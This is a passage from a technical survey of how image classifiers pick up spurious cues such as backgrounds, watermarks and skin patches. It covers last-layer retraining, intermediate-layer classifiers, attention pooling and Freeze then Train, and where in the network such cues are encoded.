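The new head raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on each. It came within 1.5 points of group DRO, or beat it, on every data set except MultiNLI. Group DRO requires group labels for every training example, whereas the new head requires them only for the held-out examples. Most competing methods also use a held-out set with group labels, but only to choose their settings. Deep feature reweighting also fits parameters on that set, which gives it an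 advantage over them.

The images used to retrain the head have to be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on data from the original training set worked considerably less well. This is probably because the network has already fitted those images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so their representations look more reliable than those of new images and are a poor guide to which entries of z to trust.

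Lee and colleagues also retrained only the head but reached 89.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9%. They started from a worse network, which may account for all the difference. They also started from the old head instead of a fresh one. Their 400 images are too few to determine the head's 4,098 parameters, so many heads fit the images equally well, and training that begins at the old head may stop at one that still gives some weight to the background.

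### Is the bird in the representation?

Last-layer retraining can work only if a linear head can extract the core feature from z. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states the same condition for all variants of the method.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by cutting out the birds and placing them on plain grey. A network trained on the usual data scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as the task allowed. They also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The head in the worked example has this additive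 form, and it would classify every bird correctly on a grey background, where s is about 0.

These networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned features of birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. To remove this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on "Dominoes", images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1 and serves as the cue. The bottom picture is the core feature, a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the cue matched the label in every training image, the network did not use the bottom picture and scored 0% on the worst group.

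Blacking out the top picture would not show whether the network had learned anything about the bottom one, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and the network may treat an empty space as a 1. The test instead used a linear probe, fitted to the frozen representation on balanced images. When the bottom picture was a digit or an item of clothing, the probe identified it with high accuracy, although the network's own head had made no use of that picture. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three versions.

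Retraining the last layer gave more mixed results on a large network trained on ImageNet. Such networks tend to classify by texture. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by fitting a new head on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed. Training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4%. The old head was therefore responsible for part of the preference for texture, but most of the gain from full training required changing other layers. A new head also helped little on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. Trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images, it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network raised it to 45.7%, as one would expect if corruptions require changes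 nearer the input.

Anyone with a balanced held-out set can check the assumption for a particular network by fitting a linear head to the frozen z and comparing its worst-group accuracy with that of a similar network trained without the cue. If the head does worse but the gap shrinks as the balanced set grows, the likely cause is too little data. If the gap remains however many images the head trains on, the core feature is not linearly readable from z. A non-linear classifier fitted to the same z can then show whether the information is missing or only entangled with the cue, which affects the choice of repair.

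Kirichenko and colleagues found one such failure themselves. In the version of Dominoes with cars and trucks, when the digit matched the label in every training image, the probe could not identify the vehicle well from the representation. Telling a car from a truck is much harder than telling a 0 from a 1. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, the probe could identify the vehicle again.

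## When retraining the last layer is not enough

With the cars and trucks, last-layer retraining failed because the network had not learned the core feature. It can also fail when the network has learned that feature, because the penultimate representation z may mix the feature with the cue or encode it too weakly for a head to use. The best repair depends on which of these caused the failure.

### Entanglement in one unit

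Suppose the layer before the penultimate one outputs two numbers for each Waterbirds image, c for the bird (the core feature) and s for the background (the cue), coded as in the previous section's example. The penultimate layer is a single unit that computes z = c + s. In the source data the bird and the background nearly always agree, so z is nearly always 2 or −2 and predicts the label well. A better representation would therefore reduce the training loss only slightly.

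| Image | c | s | z = c + s | z after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A head computes wz + b and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water both have z = 0, so both get the score b and the same prediction, which is wrong for one of the groups. On balanced data, no head can exceed 75% accuracy, and every head has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, however many images it trains on. The core feature and the cue are entangled, meaning the head cannot use one without the other.

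Retraining the layer before the head can fix this. Suppose the unit computes z = u₁c + u₂s, with weights starting at (1, 1) and the head frozen at w = 1 and b = 0. With labels coded as ±1, the squared loss on balanced data is (u₁ − 1)² + u₂². Training leaves u₁ at 1 and takes u₂ to 0, so z becomes c. A new head could also bypass the unit and use the earlier layer's output (c, s) directly, with weights (1, 0).

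A unit that mixes core and cue does not always cause entanglement. If z has a second unit that outputs s alone, a head with weights 1 and −1 computes (c + s) − s = c and classifies every image correctly. Entanglement is therefore a property of the whole representation. Finding single units that respond to both the bird and the background doesn't prove that a new head must fail.

A non-linear classifier can sometimes separate groups that a linear head cannot. If z consists of s and the product c·s, the core feature c is the product of the two entries. A small non-linear classifier can learn this product, while a linear head still gets at most three groups right. If z = c + s, a non-linear classifier fails too, because the two rare groups have the same z. That failure would suggest that the core feature is missing from the network, even though the layer below still has it. Only a probe on that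 layer would detect it.

### When the network has not learned the core feature

A strong cue can slow the learning of the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was a function of some entries, such as their product, and the cue was a simpler function of other entries. Let λ be the probability that the cue agrees with the label. In their analysis, once part of the network has learned the cue, the gradient for learning the core feature in the rest of the network shrinks by a factor of 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 1 when the cue is uninformative (λ = 0.5), 0.19 at λ = 0.95, 0.04 at λ = 0.99 and 0 at λ = 1. The gradient shrinks because a strong cue already predicts most of the labels, so little loss is left to reduce.

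This fits the result for cars and trucks, which the network learned to tell apart only when a few digits did not match the label. With unlimited data, Qiu and colleagues' networks learned the core feature even at λ = 0.99, but more slowly. With limited data, slower learning led to worse results. If the core feature is missing from every layer, the lower layers have to learn it from new data or get it from pretraining.

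Qiu and colleagues also describe when retraining the last layer works. In their networks, some units specialised in the core feature and others in the cue, and retraining mainly reduced the weights on the cue's units. In image networks, they fitted one head to predict the label and another to predict the cue, and few units had large weights in both. They caution that the core feature and the cue are in separate inputs in their artificial data, which may not be true of real data.

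### Classifiers on intermediate layers

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether the penultimate representation is the best place for a new head. They took published networks, froze them and trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer l:

ILC_l(x) = W_l r_l(x) + b_l,

where r_l(x) is the representation at layer l. They then compared the best classifier below the penultimate layer with one on the penultimate representation, which is last-layer retraining. The table shows how many points of accuracy the earlier layer gained when target data were plentiful.

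| Data set | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Multi-CelebA (worst group) | +6.3 | not listed |

In coloured MNIST, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Some training labels are wrong, and the digit's colour predicts them better than the digit itself does. Multi-CelebA is a version of CelebA with several cues. Earlier layers helped ResNets considerably on three of the four data sets but made little difference to vision transformers.

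These gains are upper limits, because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images, while last-layer retraining involved no choice of layer. In a separate comparison that did not choose the layer on test images, earlier layers led last-layer retraining by 3.2 points on Multi-CelebA (79.6% against 76.4%), 1.1 on CelebA and 0.1 on Waterbirds. Their lead was larger when target data were scarce. With at most 3% of the balanced images, it was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on Multi-CelebA.

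For corrupted images, the last layers of a ResNet-18 probably lose information that the target task needs. Earlier layers have more outputs, but this explains little of their advantage. On CIFAR-10 images, the best layer has 4,096 outputs and the penultimate representation has 512. Uselis and Oh used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce every layer to the 512 directions in which its representations vary most. The best layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%, while the penultimate layer stayed at 69.9%. A non-linear classifier on the penultimate representation raised accuracy only from 70.3% to 71.0%, compared with 75.7% for a linear classifier two layers earlier.

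Uselis and Oh also trained the classifiers on source data alone. For Waterbirds and CelebA they used networks released by Kirichenko and colleagues, so the results are directly relevant to the successes of last-layer retraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Original head | New head on the penultimate layer, source data | Best earlier layer, source data |
|---|---|---|---|
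| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| Multi-CelebA | not listed | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The 26-point gain on CelebA is striking because the new classifier was trained on the same skewed images as the network. But Uselis and Oh used group-labelled validation images to choose the layer and settings. An engineer who has such images can instead train a new last layer on them, which did better in the previous section's experiments.

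Refitting the head on the source data also helped a little, but Uselis and Oh do not explain why. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar gain with a strong penalty on the head's weights. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, whose experiments used no explicit penalty, found no gain when the retraining data had the same group balance as the source data. The penalty may account for the difference.

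### Why earlier layers can do better

Uselis and Oh propose that earlier representations are less sensitive to distribution shift. For a group g, such as blond men in CelebA, they compute

sens_l = |1 − dist_l(train_g, test_g) / dist_l(train_g, train_g)|,

where dist_l is the average squared distance between two sets of representations at layer l. If training images of blond men are 4 apart on average and test images are 6 away from them, the score is |1 − 6/4| = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another. On CelebA and Multi-CelebA, the rarest groups had the highest scores, and their scores were much higher in the penultimate layer than in intermediate ones.

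The measurement supports a narrower explanation than sensitivity to shift. Within a group, training and test images come from the same distribution, so a difference between them must come mostly from the network having trained on only one of the sets. Uselis and Oh also suggest this, saying that the last layers may have memorised the rare images. Memorisation would explain why earlier layers have a large advantage when classifiers are trained on source images, but almost none on Waterbirds with plenty of new images, where the last layer gets 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%.

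A related idea is neural collapse, in which the representations of all training images of a class shrink towards a single point. In Uselis and Oh's ResNet-18 on CIFAR images, the classes were most tightly clustered in the penultimate layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tried to explain the success of new heads by neural collapse, but the collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on Waterbirds, CelebA or two text data sets. If memorisation is the cause, it probably takes a milder form on those data sets.

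Moving the classifier to an earlier layer also discards all the layers after it. On CelebA with source data only, a classifier on the fifth of the eight layers that Uselis and Oh count in a ResNet-50 reached 80.6%, but reading from that layer discards the last two of the network's four blocks. In their experiments, accuracy on data like the source data was usually highest at or near the last layer, so reading from an earlier layer loses some of that accuracy. Because Uselis and Oh kept every network frozen, their results show where a linear classifier can read the core feature, but not whether retraining the discarded blocks would have worked better.

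### Average pooling as a source of mixing

The eighth layer in that count is average pooling, the last step before the head in a ResNet. In a ResNet-50, the final block produces 2,048 feature maps, each with one value for every position on a coarse grid over the image. Pooling replaces each map with its average, and z is the vector of these 2,048 averages.

If a map has only two positions, with value c over the bird and value s over the background, its average is (c + s)/2, the entangled unit from the worked example. Before pooling, a classifier can use c and s separately.

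Uselis and Oh's results suggest that pooling matters in practice. Their seventh layer is the final block before pooling. With source data only, a classifier on that layer reached 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.4% after pooling. The two classifiers read the same maps, so all 7.3 points come from the positions that pooling removes. (A classifier on the unpooled maps also has many more weights.)

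Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace entanglement mainly to this step. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Dominoes images that pair a digit, the cue, with a small photograph. To measure how much each part of the image matters, they replace the photograph with one from another image and record how much the network's output changes, E_core. They do the same for the digit to get E_spu. Their score is the average of

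E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%.

If replacing the photograph changes the output by 3 and replacing the digit changes it by 1, the score is 75%. Whole feature maps scored around 50%, so they responded to both parts. Single positions within a map often scored near 0% or 100%, so they often responded to only one part, as in the two-position example.

Chew and Wang then replaced average pooling with an attention module, which computes a weight for each position from the image's own feature maps. The pooled value becomes a weighted sum, so the module can give the bird's position a weight of 1 and the background's a weight of 0. They trained only the module and the head, on balanced target data. The table gives the share of the core feature's effect on the network's final output.

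| Layers retrained on balanced data | Core feature's share of the effect (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9 |
| Head | 81.6 |
| Head and an added layer after pooling | 83.0 |
| Head and the last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
| Head and attention module in place of pooling | 95.2 |

A network trained on data without the digit cue scored 95.6%, so the attention module removed almost all of the digit's influence. Retraining the last convolutional layer helped much less, although it changes more parameters than the module. Adding a layer after pooling barely helped, as expected if pooling has already mixed the features.

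The gains in accuracy were smaller. On Dominoes, accuracy on images where cue and label disagree was 67.5% for the original network, 75.6% with a new head and 79.0% with the attention module. Across six data sets, the module beat a new head by 1.2 points (CelebA) to 4.0 points (Spawrious, a set of computer-generated images). After last-layer retraining, some of the digit's remaining influence on the output was evidently too weak to change the predicted class.

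On Waterbirds, accuracy was 73.3% with a new head, 74.6% with the module, and 76.7% with Group DRO, which trains the whole network. All three are far below the 92.9% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with a new head on a pretrained network, though the figures are not directly comparable because these three cover all images where bird and background disagree. Chew and Wang started from random parameters, and 4,795 training images are probably too few for the lower layers to learn reliable bird features, which changes to the pooling step cannot supply.

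The attention module also gave no advantage on coloured MNIST, where the cue covers the same pixels as the digit. Uselis and Oh found that the best layer of a ResNet-18 for that task was the sixth, one block before the input to pooling. So if the cue and core feature share positions, the last block can mix them before pooling does.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Most tests of last-layer retraining use purpose-built benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to classifying photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the 17,881 benign images show coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the 2,513 malignant images do, so the patches are a spurious cue for "benign".

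Balanced retraining data must include malignant lesions with patches. No such images existed, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images, 60 for retraining and 479 for testing. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on the original images, then refitted its last layer using Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Group | Before retraining | New head |
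|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch (pasted) | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points on the worst group, but they define that group as the one that was worst before retraining. After retraining, benign lesions without patches became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose less, from 64.4% to 77.7%. In a screening tool, the new head would miss fewer cancers but raise many more false alarms.

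To see whether the retrained network still used the patches, they drew class activation maps. At each position, such a map adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in the head:

M(position) = Σ_j w_j A_j(position).

The average of M equals the head's score minus its fixed offset b, because z_j is the average of A_j. M therefore shows how much each image region contributes to the score. On some benign images with patches, the new head relied on the lesion alone, while on others it still drew part of its score from the patch, though less than from the lesion.

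Retraining had set 96% of the head's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Among the remaining units, Le and colleagues found some that responded only to the lesion and others that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. They conclude that last-layer retraining improves accuracy but remains susceptible to the cue. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings on skin images may not carry over to other data. Evidence from single units is also limited because the head might use another unit to cancel a mixed unit's response to the patch, as in the (c + s) − s example.

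The original network's accuracy on malignant lesions was 65.0% with pasted patches and 64.4% without, although the patches should have lowered it if the network took them as a sign of a benign lesion. The network probably missed many cancers because malignant images made up only 12% of its training data. After retraining, it was most accurate on malignant lesions with patches, which is the opposite of what the cue would cause. The new head may have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of cancer, since they appeared only on malignant images.

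The Waterbirds results in the same paper give clearer evidence that the model still uses the background after retraining. Accuracy on landbirds was 95.6% on land and 91.3% on water, and accuracy on waterbirds was 95.1% on water and 92.6% on land. Each type of bird was therefore classified 2.5 to 4.2 points more accurately on its usual background, compared with 13 to 24 points before retraining.

### When the label is noisier than the cue

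Training on skewed data can also weaken a core feature that the network learned in pretraining. According to *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023), this can happen when the link between the core feature and the label is noisier (core noise) than the link between the cue and the label (cue noise). In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so core noise is 0%, and the background disagrees with the label in 5% of the training images, so cue noise is 5%. If annotators mislabelled one bird in ten, core noise would be 10%, more than the cue noise.

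Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y. Let u be the core signal, with variance 1. In the source data

y = u + ε_core and x₂ = y + ε_cue,

where x₂ is the cue and the two errors are independent, with standard deviations η_core and η_cue. A network that predicts αu + (1 − α)x₂ makes the error −α ε_core + (1 − α) ε_cue. The average square of this is α²η_core² + (1 − α)²η_cue², which is smallest at

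α = η_cue² / (η_core² + η_cue²).

Training therefore gives more weight to whichever feature is less noisy. In the previous section's example, this trade-off appeared in the head, where a new head could undo it, but here it affects the layers below.

Suppose the representation has one unit, z = αu + (1 − α)x₂. In the target data, the cue x₂ no longer depends on the label, so x₂ = ε_cue. The new head can only multiply z by a number. If α is small, that number must be large to recover u, which also amplifies the cue's noise. The table gives the average squared error of the best head in two cases.

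| η_core | η_cue | α | Best multiplier | Error with the new head | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.090 |

In the first case, the new head is nearly perfect. In the second, its error is six times the minimum because the core feature, though present in the representation, is too faint for the head to use.

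Ye and colleagues prove results of this kind for representations with several units, assuming unlimited training data and very small training steps. When core noise is smaller than cue noise, the error after last-layer retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_cue² times the minimum, or 1.11 in the first case. When core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the error that grows with the same ratio. Their target data are also easier than balanced Waterbirds, because the cue shrinks to a little noise, whereas half of all balanced Waterbirds images have a strong background that points to the wrong label.

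To test the condition on images, they took networks pretrained on ImageNet and flipped some of the training labels to create core noise. They fitted one head to the pretrained network as it was and another after ordinary training on the skewed source data. On Dominoes, source training improved the new head's accuracy by 6.7 points when the labels were clean enough and reduced it by up to 12 points when they were much noisier than the digit. On Waterbirds, source training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. It was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the cue noise of 5%.

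CelebA fits the condition less well. Ye and colleagues removed images until its cue noise was 6%, yet source training still helped by 0.5 points at 10% core noise. The gain shrank from 2.5 points, as the theory predicts, but did not become a loss at the threshold. The threshold comes from a linear model, and real networks have many units, so it is better to treat the condition as a tendency.

### Freezing features before source training

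Ye and colleagues' remedy is to protect some pretrained features from the source labels. Their algorithm, Freeze then Train, has these steps:

1. Run the training images through the pretrained network and use PCA to find the directions in which its representations vary most. Keep enough directions to fill a fraction p of the final representation, and freeze them together with the network that produces them.
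2. Make a second copy of the pretrained network to fill the rest of the representation. Train this copy and a head on the source data in the ordinary way, with the head reading both parts.
3. Discard the head and fit a new one on target data.

PCA ignores the labels, so it keeps a strong core feature even when the cue predicts the labels better. Ye and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, the error after step 3 approaches the minimum for almost any noise levels if the frozen part is large enough to hold all the strong directions of the core feature.

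The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as a percentage. With p = 0 the method is ordinary training, and with p = 1 the network never trains on the source data.

| Core noise | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Average over six noise levels | 91.4 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

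(These accuracies are higher than those of Kirichenko and colleagues partly because Ye and colleagues count only two groups, one for each background.)

Freezing half of the features barely lowers accuracy with clean labels and raises it by 5.5 points with the noisiest labels. But the last column, where only the head is trained on bird labels, does nearly as well on average. Most of the protection must therefore come from ImageNet pretraining, where the network already learned about birds. On CelebA, where pretraining probably helps less with hair colour, Freeze then Train with p = 0.25 averaged 94.5%, against 94.2% for ordinary training.

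The method also helped with changes of style. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Ye and colleagues trained on three styles and refitted the head on the fourth. Average accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training.

Freeze then Train needs about twice as much computation at inference, because both copies of the network have to run. It also has to be applied before source training, so it cannot repair a network already trained on skewed data. An engineer with such a network can still fit a head to the pretrained network's representation, if the pretrained network is available. If that head performs better than one fitted to the trained network, source training has damaged the core feature.

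### Comparing the head with the whole network

Retraining more layers should work better than retraining only the last layer when the network's representation lacks the core feature, encodes it weakly or mixes it with other features. Lee and colleagues found that retraining the last layer alone did slightly better than full fine-tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA, but their networks' representations already contained the core feature. Recent results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data used for retraining.

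*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports the largest gap in favour of changing the lower layers. Its method first trains new heads with the rest of the network frozen, then trains the heads and the rest of the network together. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training schedule | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 42.3 | 45.2 |
| Heads first, then the whole network | 88.0 | 86.1 |
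| Whole network from the start | 87.2 | 85.2 |

Ye and colleagues' experiment with p = 1 suggests that a pretrained representation can be useful for these tasks, although this result alone suggests otherwise. In that experiment, a balanced head on a frozen ImageNet network reached 93.2% on Waterbirds. The two papers count groups differently, but that cannot explain a difference of 50 points. The heads in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* are parts of a larger procedure that splits classes into finer ones, so their failure is weak evidence about refitting a single head on balanced data. The order of training mattered little here, since the first two blocks of results for the whole network are within a point of each other.

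The effect of group balance can easily be mistaken for an effect of layer choice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* compared retraining the last layer with ordinary whole-network training, controlling for the amount of data and its group balance. Across these matched runs, the two methods' worst-group accuracies had correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, the data set of toxic comments. A comparison that trains the last layer on balanced images and the whole network on skewed images therefore mostly measures the effect of balance.

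Subgroup balance may matter even more when more layers are retrained. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied each subgroup's share of the tuning data and measured the effect on performance. Last-layer and full fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but the effects were larger with full fine-tuning. An engineer whose target data are still somewhat skewed therefore has a reason to keep the lower layers frozen, unless a probe shows that retraining the head alone cannot work.

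There is similar evidence from language models. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained models to predict how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation, then removed shortcut features from the input and counted how often the prediction changed. On one data set, a fully fine-tuned Qwen model changed its prediction in 11% of cases, while a Qwen model with only a new head trained never did. Most of the other models relied little on shortcuts whichever layers were trained, so this clear difference is a single case.

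Even a successful new head leaves the cue in the layers below it. Qiu and colleagues found that networks kept the cue in their representation long after they had learned the core feature, especially when the two were strongly correlated. *BiasFlow* (2026) tests the consequences for frozen representations by fitting a later, biased head to them. This is separate from measuring how well the balanced head performs. If a hospital repaired a skin-lesion classifier with a balanced head and another team later used skewed images to fit its own head to the same frozen layers, the patches could become a shortcut again. Preventing that would require removing the cue from the lower layers.

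## Which layers take up a spurious cue

Replacing the head can leave the cue in the layers below it, so removing the cue requires knowing which layers learned it. The repair experiments don't identify those layers, because a repair can succeed in a layer that caused none of the damage, as with the noisy ResNet-26. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured the damage block by block, using networks in which some blocks learned from images with a spurious cue and the others learned from the same images without it.

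### Two networks trained in parallel

One could train a network on skewed data, in which the cue predicts the label, then freeze some blocks and retrain the others on clean data, in which it does not. Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid this because a block that trains on top of finished layers learns differently from one that develops alongside them. They train two networks at once. To see what happens when only the head learns from skewed data, the procedure is:

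1. Give an anchor network and a second network the same starting parameters.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of it, for example by changing the backgrounds.
3. Take one training step with the anchor on the clean batch and one with the second network on the skewed batch.
4. Overwrite every block of the second network except the head with the anchor's block.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

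In the second network, the lower blocks learned only from clean images and the head only from skewed ones. The head also adapted to the lower blocks gradually, as in ordinary training. Both networks take the same number of steps at the same learning rates, so any difference between them comes from the skew. The anchor can also train on the skewed data, and any set of blocks can take the place of the head.

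The three cues tested are a small handwritten digit that indicates the class in the upper-left corner of watermarked CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. In the clean versions, digits and backgrounds are random, and CelebA has groups of equal size. For the skewed versions, Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced either 15 in every 16 clean images ("rare" skew) or 127 in every 128 ("common" skew) with images in which the cue matches the label. If a random background matches the bird half the time, the rare skew puts about 97% of birds on their usual background, close to the 95% in the original Waterbirds, and the common skew puts 99.6% there.

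The experiments used two older convolutional networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-18), a modern one (ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer (DeiT-Ti). Each network was divided into six blocks, with the first convolutional layer as block 1, the head as block 6 and the layers between them as blocks 2 to 5. Each was trained with SGD and with AdamW, starting either from ImageNet parameters or from scratch, with five runs of each experiment. ConvNeXt-T was not trained from scratch because of the cost, and DeiT-Ti did not learn Waterbirds from scratch. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below are for networks that started from ImageNet parameters and were trained with AdamW under common skew. They are average error rates on clean test images, not worst-group error rates.

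### Encoding and forgetting

Let E_c be the error rate of a network that learned only from clean data and E_s that of a network that learned only from skewed data. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, E_c is 2.1% and E_s is 18.2%, so the skew costs 16.1 points. For any set of blocks B, Tsoy and Konstantinov define

encoding(B) = E_s − E(B clean, other blocks skewed)

forgetting(B) = E(B skewed, other blocks clean) − E_c

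Encoding is the damage that disappears when block B learns from clean data and the other blocks learn from skewed data. Forgetting is the damage that remains when B learns from skewed data and the other blocks can compensate by learning from clean data. Dividing each by the total damage, E_s − E_c, gives its share.

The table shows the four combinations for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds when B is everything below the head. The two middle rows are calculated from the paper's average error rates and shares.

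| Blocks below the head learned from | Head learned from | Error on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1 |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 2.2 |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 7.4 |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2 |

The lower blocks' encoding is 18.2 − 2.2 = 16.0 points, nearly all the damage. Their forgetting is 7.4 − 2.1 = 5.3 points, about a third as much.

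A head trained on skewed data did almost no harm on top of clean blocks. Because the backgrounds in the clean data were random, training did not push the lower blocks to make them easy to read from the penultimate representation, and the head could make little use of them. The same happened with the watermark. On test images whose watermark always matched the class, a ResNet-18 trained entirely on skewed data had a 0.3% error rate. With clean lower blocks and a skewed head, the error rate was 4.2%, the same as for a fully clean network, so the head was not using the watermark.

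In a network trained on skewed data, the head gives too much weight to the background, as Kirichenko and colleagues argue, but only because the layers below it supply the background in a usable form. The problem therefore starts in the lower blocks, even though the head is a convenient place to repair it.

### No single block explains the damage

Tsoy and Konstantinov first set B to one block at a time. If the network learned the cue in a single block, that block's share would be close to 100%, but no block's share was that high. The table gives the shares in per cent for ResNet-18 on watermarked CIFAR-10.

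| Share of the damage | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2.4 | 9.8 | 16.9 | 46.1 | 66.0 | 2.7 |
| Forgetting | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

The encoding shares add up to 144% and the forgetting shares to 11%. The first total is probably so high because the watermark has to pass through several blocks to reach the head. If either block 4 or block 5 learns only from clean images, it can filter out much of the watermark, so the shares for the two blocks include some of the same damage. In forgetting, by contrast, the five clean blocks can compensate when one block loses part of the core feature, and most of the damage appears only when several blocks lose it together.

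Tsoy and Konstantinov add that no block contributes much more than the others. Their figures support this less well for ConvNeXt-T, where block 4 has an encoding share of 76.4% on the same data set and blocks 1, 2 and 6 each have less than 5%.

Analyzing a single block can be badly misleading. In VGG-11 on CelebA, keeping block 5 clean while the others learned from skewed data raised the error rate from 21.3% to 32.5%, giving that block an encoding share of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block transmits the cue poorly, so the other blocks entangle the cue with the core feature to get it through, which corrupts the core feature.

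### The depth at which each cue enters

To allow for these interactions, Tsoy and Konstantinov add blocks to B one at a time, in order from the input upwards. A block's share is the amount by which the total rises when that block is added, so the shares add up to 100%. The table gives the encoding shares, in per cent, for a convolutional network and the transformer.

| Block | Watermark, ResNet-18 | Watermark, DeiT-Ti | Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | Waterbirds, DeiT-Ti | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, DeiT-Ti |
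|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Block 2 | 10.5 | 40.3 | 11.7 | 19.1 | −3.2 | 5.1 |
| Block 3 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 18.9 | 30.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Block 4 | 45.6 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| Block 5 | 15.7 | 4.3 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

ResNet-18 encodes the watermark most strongly in block 4, and the transformer does so in blocks 2 and 3. All four networks encode the CelebA cue most strongly in block 5, where its share is between 59% and 65%. This ordering makes sense, since a few strokes in a fixed corner are enough to tell digits apart, while recognising gender requires combining many parts of a face. Backgrounds fall in between, with shares spread over several blocks.

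Tsoy and Konstantinov say that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features. That is true of the watermark in DeiT-Ti, but on CelebA the last block before the head does most of the encoding. Their results better support the view that networks encode the cue somewhere below the head, at a depth that depends on the cue and the network. Block 1, the layer that works best for blurred images, contributes little in any of the ImageNet networks, so the results on these data sets give no reason to repair a spurious cue there.

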